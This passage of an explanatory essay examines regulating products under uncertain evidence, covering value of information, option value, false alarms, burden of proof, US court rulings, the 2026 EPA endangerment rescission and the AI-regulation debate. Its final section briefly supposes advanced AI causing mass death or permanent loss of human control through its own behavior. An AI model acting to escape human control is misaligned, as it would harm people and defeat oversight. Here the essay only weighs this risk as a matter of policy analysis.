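If the chance of harm is 30 percent, selling the product brings an annual benefit of 10 and expected annual damage of 30, for a net loss of 20 a year. Without a study, the best choice is a permanent ban, which gains and loses nothing. If the regulator suspends sales and waits for the study, there is a 70 percent chance that the product proves harmless and brings in 10 a year for the remaining 18 years. The study is therefore worth up to the expected gain of 126.

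If the chance of harm is only 5 percent, the product's expected net gain is 5 a year, or 100 over 20 years without a study. Selling it during the study gains an expected 10, and the 95 percent chance of 18 more harmless years adds 171. The total is 181, which is 81 more than without the study, so the study is worth up to 81.

| | 30% chance of harm | 5% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the study | 126 | 81 |
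| Expected result of selling during the study | −40 | +10 |
| Expected result of suspending sales during the study | 0 | 0 |

The study is worth doing in both cases, but the regulator should suspend sales if the chance of harm is 30 percent and allow them if it is 5 percent. The two choices are equally good at 10 percent, which is this product's action threshold. A company can therefore be right that more research is needed but wrong that it should keep selling in the meantime.

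Research does not help with a decision if no result could change it. For example, if a study could only move the estimated chance of harm from 30 percent to 20 or 40 percent, and the regulator would want the product off the market at either figure, there is no reason to wait for it.

A study can also take too long to be worth waiting for. If a product has a 30 percent chance of being harmful and stays on sale during the study, waiting more than about five years for the result is worse than banning the product immediately and never learning whether it was harmless.

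The EPA has made a similar calculation for real testing methods. Its *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* compares a traditional assessment, based on a two-year rodent study, with a newer one that looks for changes in gene activity after five days. The newer method is faster and cheaper but probably less certain. In the middle scenario in Hagiwara (2023, *Case Study Results*), the traditional assessment would save society $143 billion over 20 years if its results were available immediately. But it takes eight years, and that delay costs $169 billion, which leaves society $26 billion worse off than deciding on existing evidence. The newer assessment would save $133 billion if its results were immediate, and its six-month delay costs $12 billion, which leaves society $121 billion better off.

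The EPA was evaluating its own method, and the dollar figures are hypothetical. The result also depends on how bad the illness is, because a more serious possible harm weakens the case for waiting while people are exposed. The middle scenario values a case of chronic illness at $10,000 a year. When Hagiwara lowered this to $1,000, the eight-year assessment became worth waiting for. At $110,000, a figure meant for fatal illness, even six months was too long to wait.

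Speed can matter more than precision. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* (Price, Hubbell and colleagues, 2021) compared five hypothetical testing methods and found that making a test five times faster or cheaper could do more good than making it five times less uncertain. Precision mattered about as much as speed and cost when regulators had to make finer distinctions between risks.

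### Keeping options open

Waiting is more valuable when one of the choices is permanent. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed this for the development of wild land, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

A planner is deciding whether to dam a wild valley. The dam would be worth 6 in the future. The wild valley might turn out to be worth 10 or nothing, with equal chances, so it is worth 5 on average. Comparing the averages favors building the dam, but if the planner waits until the valley's value is known, they can keep the valley if it is worth 10 and build the dam if it is worth nothing. The average result of waiting is 8, which is 2 more than the dam. That extra 2 is the *option value* of leaving the valley alone for now. Waiting is better unless the delay loses more than 2, for example in electricity the dam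 would have produced.

Anthony Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the result in a form that amounts to this, where *D* is the future value of developing the land and *P* the future value of preserving it:

option value = E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

E is the expected value. The first term is the average result of learning and then choosing, and the second is the result of choosing now based on the averages. Option value is never negative, because planners who wait can always ignore what they learn and do what looked best before. It also does not depend on the planner being cautious.

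The argument for waiting holds only if waiting brings new information. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. If nobody is studying the land, a planner who waits ten years may know no more than before.

Selling a product may be harder to undo than restricting it, though companies that call for more research tend to present the restriction as the drastic step. A regulator can lift a ban, but nobody can take asbestos fibers out of a roofer's lungs or collect the lead that cars have spread over a city. Option value therefore favors keeping such products off the market until the evidence is available.

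Restrictions can also be hard to undo. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, points out that the costs of a policy may be irreversible when the money goes into equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. Anthony Fisher shows that the option value of an unspoiled valley is mathematically the same as the value to a firm of postponing an investment it could not recover. A company that would have to scrap one factory and build another has the same reason to wait for better evidence as a planner deciding whether to develop the valley.

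Irreversible effects can reverse both answers in the example. Suppose that suspending sales for two years would permanently end production by bankrupting the only company able to make the product. At a 30 percent chance of harm, selling during the study still loses an expected 40, but it preserves an expected later gain of 126, so the regulator should let sales continue. Alternatively, suppose that if the product is harmful, each year of sales does damage of 100 immediately and another 200 of unpreventable damage in later years. At a 5 percent chance of harm, the expected damage is 15 for each year of sales, more than the benefit of 10, so the regulator should suspend sales.

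Regulators should check any company's claim that a pause in sales would destroy its business. Ethyl stopped selling its lead additive for about a year in 1925 and 1926, and the business then prospered for decades.

### When researchers need the product in use

Some questions are impossible to answer while a product is off the market. David Edsall made this argument about leaded gasoline in 1925, and it can be a good one. If the two-year study required general sales and the chance of harm were 30 percent, the regulator would have to choose between a permanent ban, worth nothing, and two years of sales followed by an informed decision, worth 86. But if sales in one city with a tenth of the population would answer the question equally well, the expected loss during the study would fall from 40 to 4.

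*A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies With, Without, or Only* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) sets out four options for a health service considering a new treatment: approve it, approve it while research continues, allow it only within a study, or reject it. Rare side effects may appear only once many people use a treatment, which favors wider use. But general approval can make good research impossible. Patients who can get the treatment anyway have little reason to join a trial that might not give it to them, and the manufacturer has little reason to help.

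Claxton and colleagues think it is sometimes right to restrict even a promising treatment to research, because early access can prevent evidence from being collected, and future patients would lose more from that than today's patients would gain. Restricting a treatment can also be right if approval would commit money that could not be recovered. Widespread use of leaded gasoline also made evidence harder to collect, because it left researchers without an uncontaminated comparison group.

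### False alarms

Regulators who act before the evidence is complete will sometimes be wrong. In 1977, after studies found that saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, the United States required a warning label on foods containing it. Scientists later concluded that saccharin does not have this effect in people, and the government dropped the requirement in 2000. Hansen and Tickner write in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that nobody in 1977 could have known that the result would not apply to humans. Waiting for certainty would have taken more than 20 years, and the mistake did fairly little harm because people could still buy saccharin.

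In 1992 the FDA took silicone breast implants off the general market because manufacturers had not shown that they were safe, but it allowed them in clinical studies, mainly for women who had lost a breast to cancer. Many women believed their implants had given them lupus or similar diseases. In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, found no good evidence of this, and in 2006 the FDA allowed general sales again. By then, lawsuits had driven the manufacturer Dow Corning into bankruptcy. The implants did have other problems, including ruptures and, with some textured types, a rare lymphoma. The alarm about lupus was probably false, but the FDA was right that the companies had not done the research.

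Precaution can also kill people. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, but about 40 million people got the vaccine before the program was suspended in December. By then officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was several times as common among vaccinated people as among the unvaccinated.

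One of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. This would have kept the vaccine available without committing to injections that could not be undone. The director of the Center for Disease Control thought that distributing stored vaccine would take too long and people might die while they waited. His worry was reasonable, because in 1957 the flu had spread faster than the vaccine. But Hansen and Tickner report that the committee never really discussed the suggestion, so nobody properly weighed the delay against the risk of injecting 200 million people.

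### How common are false alarms?

Critics of precaution often say it leads to many needless regulations. To test this, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged cases, most of them from a few books and articles by such critics. They checked each allegation against reviews by international scientific bodies or, where none existed, against national reviews or journal articles. They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if the authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist.

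| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Breast implants |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could raise another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were the swine flu program, American restrictions on irradiating food to kill germs, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn because of a plant disease that turned out to be much milder than expected. Only saccharin and irradiation involved restrictions on a product.

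The count depends heavily on the definitions. If all 32 disputed risks turned out not to exist, and regulators had acted on each of them, there would be 36 false positives instead of four. Requiring strong evidence that a product is harmless before calling a restriction mistaken also resembles the more-research defense, which requires strong evidence of harm before restricting a product. The review leaves out false alarms that caused harm without any regulation, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which led many British parents to refuse the vaccine.

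Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) first published the analysis in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply in the same journal, Cox (2007) objected that they had labeled many highly uncertain risks "real", for example by treating ambiguous associations as proven causes and regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. He argued that even nonexistent risks could count as real under such criteria. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but stand by their main finding.

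The review also concludes that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, but its method cannot establish this. It examined only cases that someone had already called false positives, and did not sample from all regulations or count the harmful products that regulators had missed. The review is good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, but it does not show how often precaution goes wrong.

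### When the replacement does harm

A justified restriction can create a new problem. When American refiners had to remove lead from gasoline, for example, many replaced it with MTBE, an additive that also prevents engine knock. MTBE dissolves easily in water, breaks down slowly and smells like turpentine. It causes cancer in rats and mice, and the EPA considers it a possible cause of cancer in people.

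In 1979 the EPA allowed refiners to use MTBE after finding that it would not damage catalytic converters or worsen exhaust fumes. The agency did not consider groundwater. McGarity's *MTBE* reports from court records that within a year of the start of American production, MTBE was turning up in gasoline leaks in New Jersey and Maryland. Oil companies paid for studies of the effects of inhaling it, but rejected suggestions from their own trade association's toxicology group to test it in drinking water.

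At a meeting in 1986, EPA staff raised the danger MTBE posed to groundwater and said that about 30 percent of the country's more than 700,000 underground fuel tanks leaked. ARCO, which made MTBE, replied that no more testing was needed. Two years later the companies agreed to some tests, but very few examined the effects of swallowing it. Congress then required cleaner-burning gasoline in the most polluted cities starting in the 1990s, and refiners used MTBE to make most of it.

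Santa Monica, California, found MTBE in its water in 1995 and eventually closed seven wells that had supplied more than half of the city's drinking water. California's governor ordered a ban in 1999. By early 2000, Americans had been using MTBE for two decades, but nobody had reported a study of the health effects of drinking it.

McGarity does not think critics of regulation can fairly blame the MTBE pollution of wells on the decision to remove lead from gasoline. He is a law professor who favors strong regulation, and a plaintiffs' law firm helped him gather his material. When the EPA ordered the phase-down, the American oil industry had not yet chosen MTBE as a replacement for lead, so the agency could hardly have foreseen the problem. He also argues that a country with polluted wells is far better off than one that kept leaded gasoline and had hundreds of thousands of mentally impaired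 children.

He is right that postponing the removal of lead would have been a mistake, but postponing the widespread use of MTBE could have been wise. A drinking-water study might have led regulators to require stronger tanks or a different additive before the chemical was in a large share of the country's gasoline. In this case, the government was asking for more research and the companies were resisting it.

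The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued, as a general objection to regulation of this kind, that precaution creates risks of its own. McGarity summarizes how this can happen. The replacement for a restricted product may be dangerous, or people may lose the product's health benefits. A rule may protect one group by exposing another. The cost of complying may also damage health, for example by leaving people with less money to spend on their health. The National Academies note that the argument for erring on the side of caution assumes that removing a suspected hazard will not create significant new risks.

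The possibility that people will switch to something worse is a strong objection to banning everything that might be dangerous. In the two-year example, suspending sales at a 30 percent chance of harm avoids an expected loss of 20 a year. If people would switch to a substitute with an expected loss of 25 a year, the regulator should leave the original product on sale.

The objection also applies to delay, since leaving a product on sale creates risks. And regulators often have options between a ban and doing nothing. In the late 1970s, scientists found that the nitrites used to preserve bacon could form cancer-causing chemicals. Banning nitrites might have increased botulism, a deadly food poisoning that nitrites prevent. In 1978 the government instead required producers to use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring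 began, nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of the cancer-causing chemicals, according to Hansen and Tickner.

### Conditions for a justified delay

A company has a good case for keeping a product on sale during research if it can meet four conditions together.

1. *The study is under way.* A call for research that nobody has designed or paid for brings no new information, as with the follow-up on leaded gasoline that the Public Health Service never carried out.
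2. *The result could change the decision.* The company and the regulator should be able to say beforehand which findings would lead to a restriction and which would not.
3. *The study has an end date.* They should also agree on what happens if the results are late or unclear. If sales simply continue, the company profits from every delay, so a better rule is usually that sales stop on that date unless the regulator decides otherwise.
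4. *The product does little harm while the study runs.* The expected harm, including any that appears later or cannot be undone, should be smaller than what people would lose if sales stopped.

If only the fourth condition fails, the study should go ahead with sales suspended or limited to the research. If the study has not started, cannot affect the decision or has no end in sight, the regulator should decide on the evidence it already has.

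## Who should have to prove that a product is dangerous or safe?

The side with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and American courts and legislators have placed that burden differently for different products. Evidence that was strong enough to restrict a gasoline additive could therefore be too weak to restrict a chemical in a factory.

### Three court decisions

The Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed the EPA to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. It had concluded that lead from exhaust posed "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children. Ethyl and other companies sued, arguing that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. In December 1974 a panel of judges,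 with one dissenting, agreed and threw out the rule. The full court reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four on March 19, 1976.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that a hurricane can endanger a town that comes through it unscathed. A law against endangering people therefore allows a regulator to act before anyone is hurt. Ethyl argued that the harm should at least be probable, but Wright refused to set a fixed probability and held that "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger the public as much as a greater risk of a lesser harm. This is the same rule as the action threshold, in which the probability needed to justify a restriction falls as the possible harm grows.

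Ethyl also argued that lead from gasoline had to be dangerous "in and of itself" to be regulated. Wright answered with an example in which airborne lead added 30 micrograms to every 100 grams of a person's blood and food added another 30. Neither amount would be dangerous alone, but the total of 60 would be. He compared Ethyl's argument to asking how much harm the fifteenth sleeping pill does to someone attempting suicide.

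The EPA still had the burden of proof, and Wright warned that it could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". But it only had to show a risk, not an injury, and the judges asked only whether its conclusion was rational. The D.C. Circuit accepted a decision based on "the inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies", so in a close case the agency would win. Herbert Needleman's study of children's teeth, published three years later, made the EPA's decision look wise. The same standard would probably have allowed a restriction on saccharin, even though the alarm about it turned out to be false.

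In 1980 the Supreme Court was stricter with OSHA, the workplace regulator, which had lowered the limit on benzene in factory air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia, and OSHA's policy was to assume that a carcinogen has no safe dose unless industry could prove otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that companies could feasibly meet. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, the court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that "safe" does not mean free of risk. Before lowering the limit, OSHA had to show that benzene at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk.

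Stevens wrote that nobody could call a one in a billion chance of dying from drinking chlorinated water significant, but that a reasonable person might well want to reduce a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor. He added that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions when interpreting the evidence.

Both courts asked for a "significant risk", but in the benzene case OSHA had to show how large the risk was at the exposures workers already faced, which it did not do until 1987. It then chose a limit of 1 part per million again, estimating that 45 years of work at that limit would cause 10 leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 95 at the old limit. The estimate gave the public a much better reason for the rule, but workers had gone nine years without its protection.

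In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's ban on asbestos. The judges did not doubt that asbestos causes cancer, but the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals, required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection. The agency had compared a ban with doing nothing, without properly examining the options in between, such as warning labels or limits on particular uses. It also had not properly studied whether substitutes, for example in car brakes, might be dangerous.

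The EPA expected the whole ban to save 148 to 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. But the court calculated that banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives, or roughly $30 million to $40 million per life. The court had good reason to question those parts of the ban. Its demand that the agency analyze every milder option was harder to justify, because a company could defeat a restriction on a proven carcinogen by pointing to an option nobody had analyzed. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016.

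### Approval before sale

In 1937 an American company dissolved a drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as a syrup, and the syrup killed more than 100 people. No law required the company to test the syrup. Since 1938 manufacturers have had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it, and since 1962 they have also had to show that it works.

When a company must prove that its drug is safe, regulators can keep the drug off the market without proving that it is dangerous. In 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly rejected the application as incomplete, although she had no proof that the drug was harmful. In late 1961 doctors in Europe and Australia linked it to severe birth defects, which eventually affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. If Kelsey had needed to prove harm,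 American pharmacies would have been selling thalidomide for about a year by then. The same rule also delays good drugs, and people who die waiting for one are harder to count than people injured by a bad drug.

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, in force since 2007, divides the burden of proof between companies and authorities. Companies that make or import at least one metric ton of a substance a year must register safety data on it before they can sell it, with more tests required at higher volumes. Authorities usually have to show that a registered substance poses an unacceptable risk before they can restrict it. For some of the most dangerous substances, including certain carcinogens, companies must also show either that they can adequately control the risk, or that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists.

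The American chemicals law of 1976 made the EPA mainly responsible for both obtaining data on a chemical and showing that it posed a risk. About 62,000 chemicals already in use stayed on the market without new tests, and the EPA generally needed some evidence of risk or wide exposure before it could order a company to test one. This made it hard for the agency to get the data it needed to show a risk unless it already had signs of one.

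### Weak and strong precaution

The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules under which scientific uncertainty alone does not justify delaying protection. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage", for which a lack of full certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures".

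This is a weak form of the precautionary principle. A government can follow it and still decide that a measure costs too much, and it doesn't specify who has to prove that a product is dangerous or safe. Some critics consider it too obvious to be useful. But companies contradict it when they argue that regulation should wait for more research, because they are treating uncertainty as a sufficient reason for delay.

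In January 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin, and agreed on a much stronger form of the precautionary principle. Their statement covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, not only serious or irreversible ones. It calls for precautionary measures even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations adopted in 1982, goes further still and states that an activity "should not proceed" if people do not fully understand its potential adverse effects.

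### Should the company have to prove safety?

Supporters of making companies prove their products are safe point out that the company creates the risk. That is a good reason to make the company pay for tests and any damage, but a weaker reason to ban the product whenever tests are inconclusive, because a ban also hurts customers who want the product.

The company also profits from the product, which affects what it wants to find out. Suppose a product earns $100 million a year and a decisive safety test costs $20 million. If the product can stay on sale until someone proves harm, as under Kehoe's rule for leaded gasoline, the test can only lose the company money, because a good result leaves sales unchanged and a bad one ends them. If the company instead needs a good result before it can start selling, and it expects a 70 percent chance of passing and then ten years of sales, the test is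 worth 0.7 × $1,000 million − $20 million, or $680 million, so the company will want to do it as soon as possible.

The risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation can give a company some reason to test a product even if it doesn't have to prove the product is safe. But a company that stands to gain $680 million from passing a test has a strong reason to design one it will pass. Making companies prove safety therefore works best if someone independent runs the test. David Michaels, for example, has proposed that companies pay for safety studies but have no control over them.

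Companies often hold data that nobody else has. The asbestos producers controlled the Saranac experiments, and DuPont knew which of its employees had worked with C8. In such cases outsiders may be unable to prove harm because the company has kept the evidence to itself. This argument for putting the burden of proof on companies is weaker for global warming, since university scientists' forecasts were about as good as Exxon's. It mainly supports a duty to produce evidence. If a company refuses to release its results, a regulator can reasonably assume that they are unfavorable.

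Lack of consent is a better reason to make the company prove that its product is safe. The children who breathed lead from exhaust never agreed to the risk, unlike an adult who buys a motorcycle knowing the dangers. Many cases fall in between, such as that of workers who know about a hazard but have no other job to go to.

### Three objections

Nobody can prove that a product is absolutely safe, because no study is large enough to rule out every risk. If a product harms a share *r* of its users, the chance that *n* users all escape harm is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. That chance is about 5 percent when *r* is 3 ÷ *n*, so a study of *n* users in which nobody is harmed can rule out, with the usual 95 percent confidence, only risks larger than about 3 ÷ *n*. Ruling out a risk of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 people, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million.

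In 1925, M. Touart demanded conclusive proof that leaded gasoline was not poisonous, a standard that no one could meet. Companies can meet a less absolute standard, and they get drugs approved every year by showing that the benefits outweigh the known risks. Some AI developers have set themselves a similar rule and add safeguards to a model if they cannot rule out that it has a dangerous ability.

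Cass Sunstein objects that because precaution creates risks of its own, strong precaution forbids everything, including precaution. The Wingspread statement would require proof of safety both from whoever proposes a vaccine and from whoever proposes to ban it, since a ban might let the disease spread. Supporters can avoid this problem by applying the rule only to new activities, but then they need a reason to think that the existing situation is safer, and often it isn't. The objection succeeds against any rule that considers the risks of only one option, but not against Principle 15, which leaves governments free to compare the risks of both.

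The burden of proving safety can also protect established companies from competition. A $20 million test is a small expense for a product that will earn $1 billion, but it would stop a small company from selling a harmless product that would earn $15 million. The problem is worse if only new products need tests, because a company might have to prove that a new solvent is safe while an older and more dangerous one stays on the market. Legislators can reduce both problems by requiring data on old products too, asking for fewer tests at low volumes, and making companies share results on the same substance, all of which REACH does.

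### A burden that grows with the danger

These arguments support nearly always requiring the company to produce the evidence it holds, and to pay for tests once there is a credible sign of harm. The company should have to prove more when the possible harm is more severe or more permanent, and when it controls more of the evidence.

The more severe a possible harm is, the lower the probability needed to justify action. Suppose early studies suggest a 10 percent chance that a product is harmful, and later studies are inconclusive. If missing the harm would be as bad as a needless ban, the threshold for action is 50 percent, so the product should stay on sale unless someone produces much stronger evidence against it. If missing the harm would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent, so the product should come off the market unless the company can show that it is much safer than it seems.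 Both decisions follow the same rule, but in the second case the burden of proof has in practice moved from the regulator to the company.

Permanent damage has a similar effect, because nobody can correct the mistake later. Control of the evidence also matters. If a company decides what outsiders may see, as happened at the Saranac Laboratory, a lack of reported harm is weak evidence that its product is safe.

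The difficulty is that someone has to judge how severe the harm could be before the evidence is complete. If imagining a disaster were enough, a critic could put the burden of proof on any company by describing one. Wright's exclusion of guesses is a useful minimum because it requires some evidence that the disaster could happen.

### The endangerment finding

In 1977 Congress broadened the wording that the courts had considered in the leaded gasoline case. The EPA must now regulate emissions from new vehicles if, in its judgment, they contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Activists asked the agency to apply this standard to greenhouse gases. It refused in 2003, saying it lacked the authority and citing "complex and still evolving science" (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026, *Eliminating the Foundation*).

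The Supreme Court rejected both reasons in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The Court said the agency could not decline to act just because some features of climate change were uncertain. It could decline only if the uncertainty was so profound that it prevented a reasoned judgment. In 2009 the EPA issued its *endangerment finding*, which concluded that greenhouse gases endanger the public and that vehicles contribute to the problem. States and industry groups challenged the finding, but the D.C. Circuit upheld it in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation, Inc. v. EPA* (2012).

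In August 2025 the EPA proposed to withdraw its 2009 endangerment finding. Its main argument was that the law did not let it regulate to protect the global climate, but it also argued that the science was too uncertain. It relied on a report by five scientists for the Department of Energy. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission*, the agency used the report to call many of the 2009 assumptions "unduly pessimistic". The National Academies replied that the evidence had grown stronger since 2009.

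*The EPA Doubles Down on Science Denial to Undo Climate Protections*, by the environmental group NRDC, accused the five of setting out to manufacture uncertainty. In January 2026 a federal court ruled that their group had broken the law on open meetings, public records and balanced membership, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The ruling is a good reason to distrust their report as a summary of the science, but it does not prove that they were insincere, and the court did not rule on their scientific claims.

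EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), which took effect on April 20, withdrew the finding and repealed all greenhouse gas limits for vehicles on the ground that the agency lacks the authority to set them. The EPA dropped the scientific argument from the final rule, although the agency's head "continues to harbor concerns" about the science of 2009.

The legal argument still relies partly on uncertainty. Kranz and colleagues quote the EPA's claim that the causal links between emissions and harm are "too uncertain, conjectural, remote". The agency also says that ending all emissions from American vehicles would change temperatures and sea levels by less than the margin of error in measuring them. This resembles Ethyl's claim that its lead had to be dangerous by itself to be regulated. The EPA can fairly ask whether a costly rule would achieve anything. But in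 2009 it found that new vehicles accounted for 4.3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. If a source that large is too small to matter, so are nearly all the others that together warm the planet.

The agency also used uncertainty as a reason to leave costs out of its accounts. It expects the repeal to add 8.3 billion metric tons of greenhouse gases by 2055, and estimates an economic result between a net cost of $180 billion and a net benefit of $920 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), these dollar figures exclude the health effects of extra soot and ozone, which the EPA considered too uncertain to price. Omitting an uncertain cost has the same effect as setting it at zero, which is almost certainly wrong, so it would have been more honest to give a range.

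Health groups, 24 states and others have asked the D.C. Circuit to restore the finding. *GHG Standards Repeal* (Johansson, 2026) reports that the court had made no final decision by early December 2026. In September the EPA also repealed most of its carbon limits for power plants. *EPA Power Repeal Faces Health Group Lawsuit* (Jones, 2026) describes a separate challenge to that decision.

If the courts had accepted a repeal based on uncertain science, a later government could have reversed it by pointing to better evidence. But if the courts agree that the EPA has no authority over greenhouse gases from vehicles, the agency can't regulate them, whatever the evidence, unless Congress changes the law.

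## Why is catastrophic AI risk called speculative, and does that justify waiting?

Opponents of AI regulation often answer warnings of catastrophe by calling the danger speculative. *Catastrophic AI risk* is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or permanent loss of human control, through misuse or its own behavior. People who call it speculative may mean that no such catastrophe has happened, that nobody can say how likely one is, that the claim can't be tested, or that the danger is decades away. Any of these could be true without the others, and they have different implications for whether governments should wait.

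### Nobody has seen it happen

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. That August Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, urged the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, to put it aside "for further study and consideration". She wrote in a letter to him that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties, but ample evidence of AI spreading misinformation and discriminating against people (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

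She also objected on practical grounds that the bill tied companies' liability to official guidance that did not exist yet, and that developers had no standard test to determine with confidence whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

Lofgren was right that no AI model had caused mass deaths, but that is weak evidence about the future. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 percent a year, four years would pass without one about 96 percent of the time. Her evidence also came from existing models, while the bill was meant to cover more powerful ones as well. Waiting for observed harm is a worse rule for a catastrophe than for a slow poison. Everyone else learned of the danger of vinyl chloride from the first cancers among workers, but the first AI catastrophe could kill many people before any regulator responded. Her practical objection about the lack of good tests is stronger. That lack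 is a reason not to make companies liable for failing tests, although it is also a reason to develop better ones.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Casper and colleagues present him as opposing it because nobody had observed the risks, which is only partly fair. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", but he also wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". His main complaint was that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that a small, specialized model might be just as dangerous, while a large one might only be doing something trivial. Someone who objects to the bill's design in this way could still want a better bill immediately. Wiener replied that the veto left AI companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive.

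Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made a more general argument that December. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) wrote that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI", meaning new kinds of risk that existing policy cannot handle. He thought discussion of such risks still relied on "research questions and hypotheticals". He also pointed to false alarms, saying that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but that far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security.

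It is sensible to ask what AI adds to existing dangers, because a model that only repeats what anyone can find with a search engine does not make the world much more dangerous. The false alarms are a fair reason to trust the people who raised them somewhat less. But GPT-2's harmlessness is little evidence that a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen would also be harmless. Casado's rule is also a version of the more-research defense, and it does not specify who must do the research or how much understanding is enough.

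Casado told a conference, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias", according to Fortune (2024), and added that people like him should have a voice but should not drive the debate. His firm, a16z, has since put a similar principle into its plan for federal legislation. *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* calls for enforcing existing laws when people use AI to do wrong, and for any new laws to define marginal risks clearly.

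### Nobody can say how likely it is

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against putting numbers on the danger. They point out that there are only a few ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases of AI wiping out humanity. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact from the frequency of small ones, because physics connects the two. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or whether people will keep control of it.

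Forecasters must therefore rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median among people with a strong record of forecasting other events was 0.38 percent.

A good forecasting record would not show whose estimate of extinction risk is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a second who is identical except that they never give any event a chance below 1 percent. With one standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate very small risks without anyone noticing.

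"AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" argues that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such estimates. The argument is that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so whoever wants the restriction has to justify the estimate. This claim about the burden of proof has some force when the restriction is severe.

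But a probability can be unknown without being low. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the uncertainty also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would probably increase the danger. The commenter agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether those policies shouldn't also work if the risk is high.

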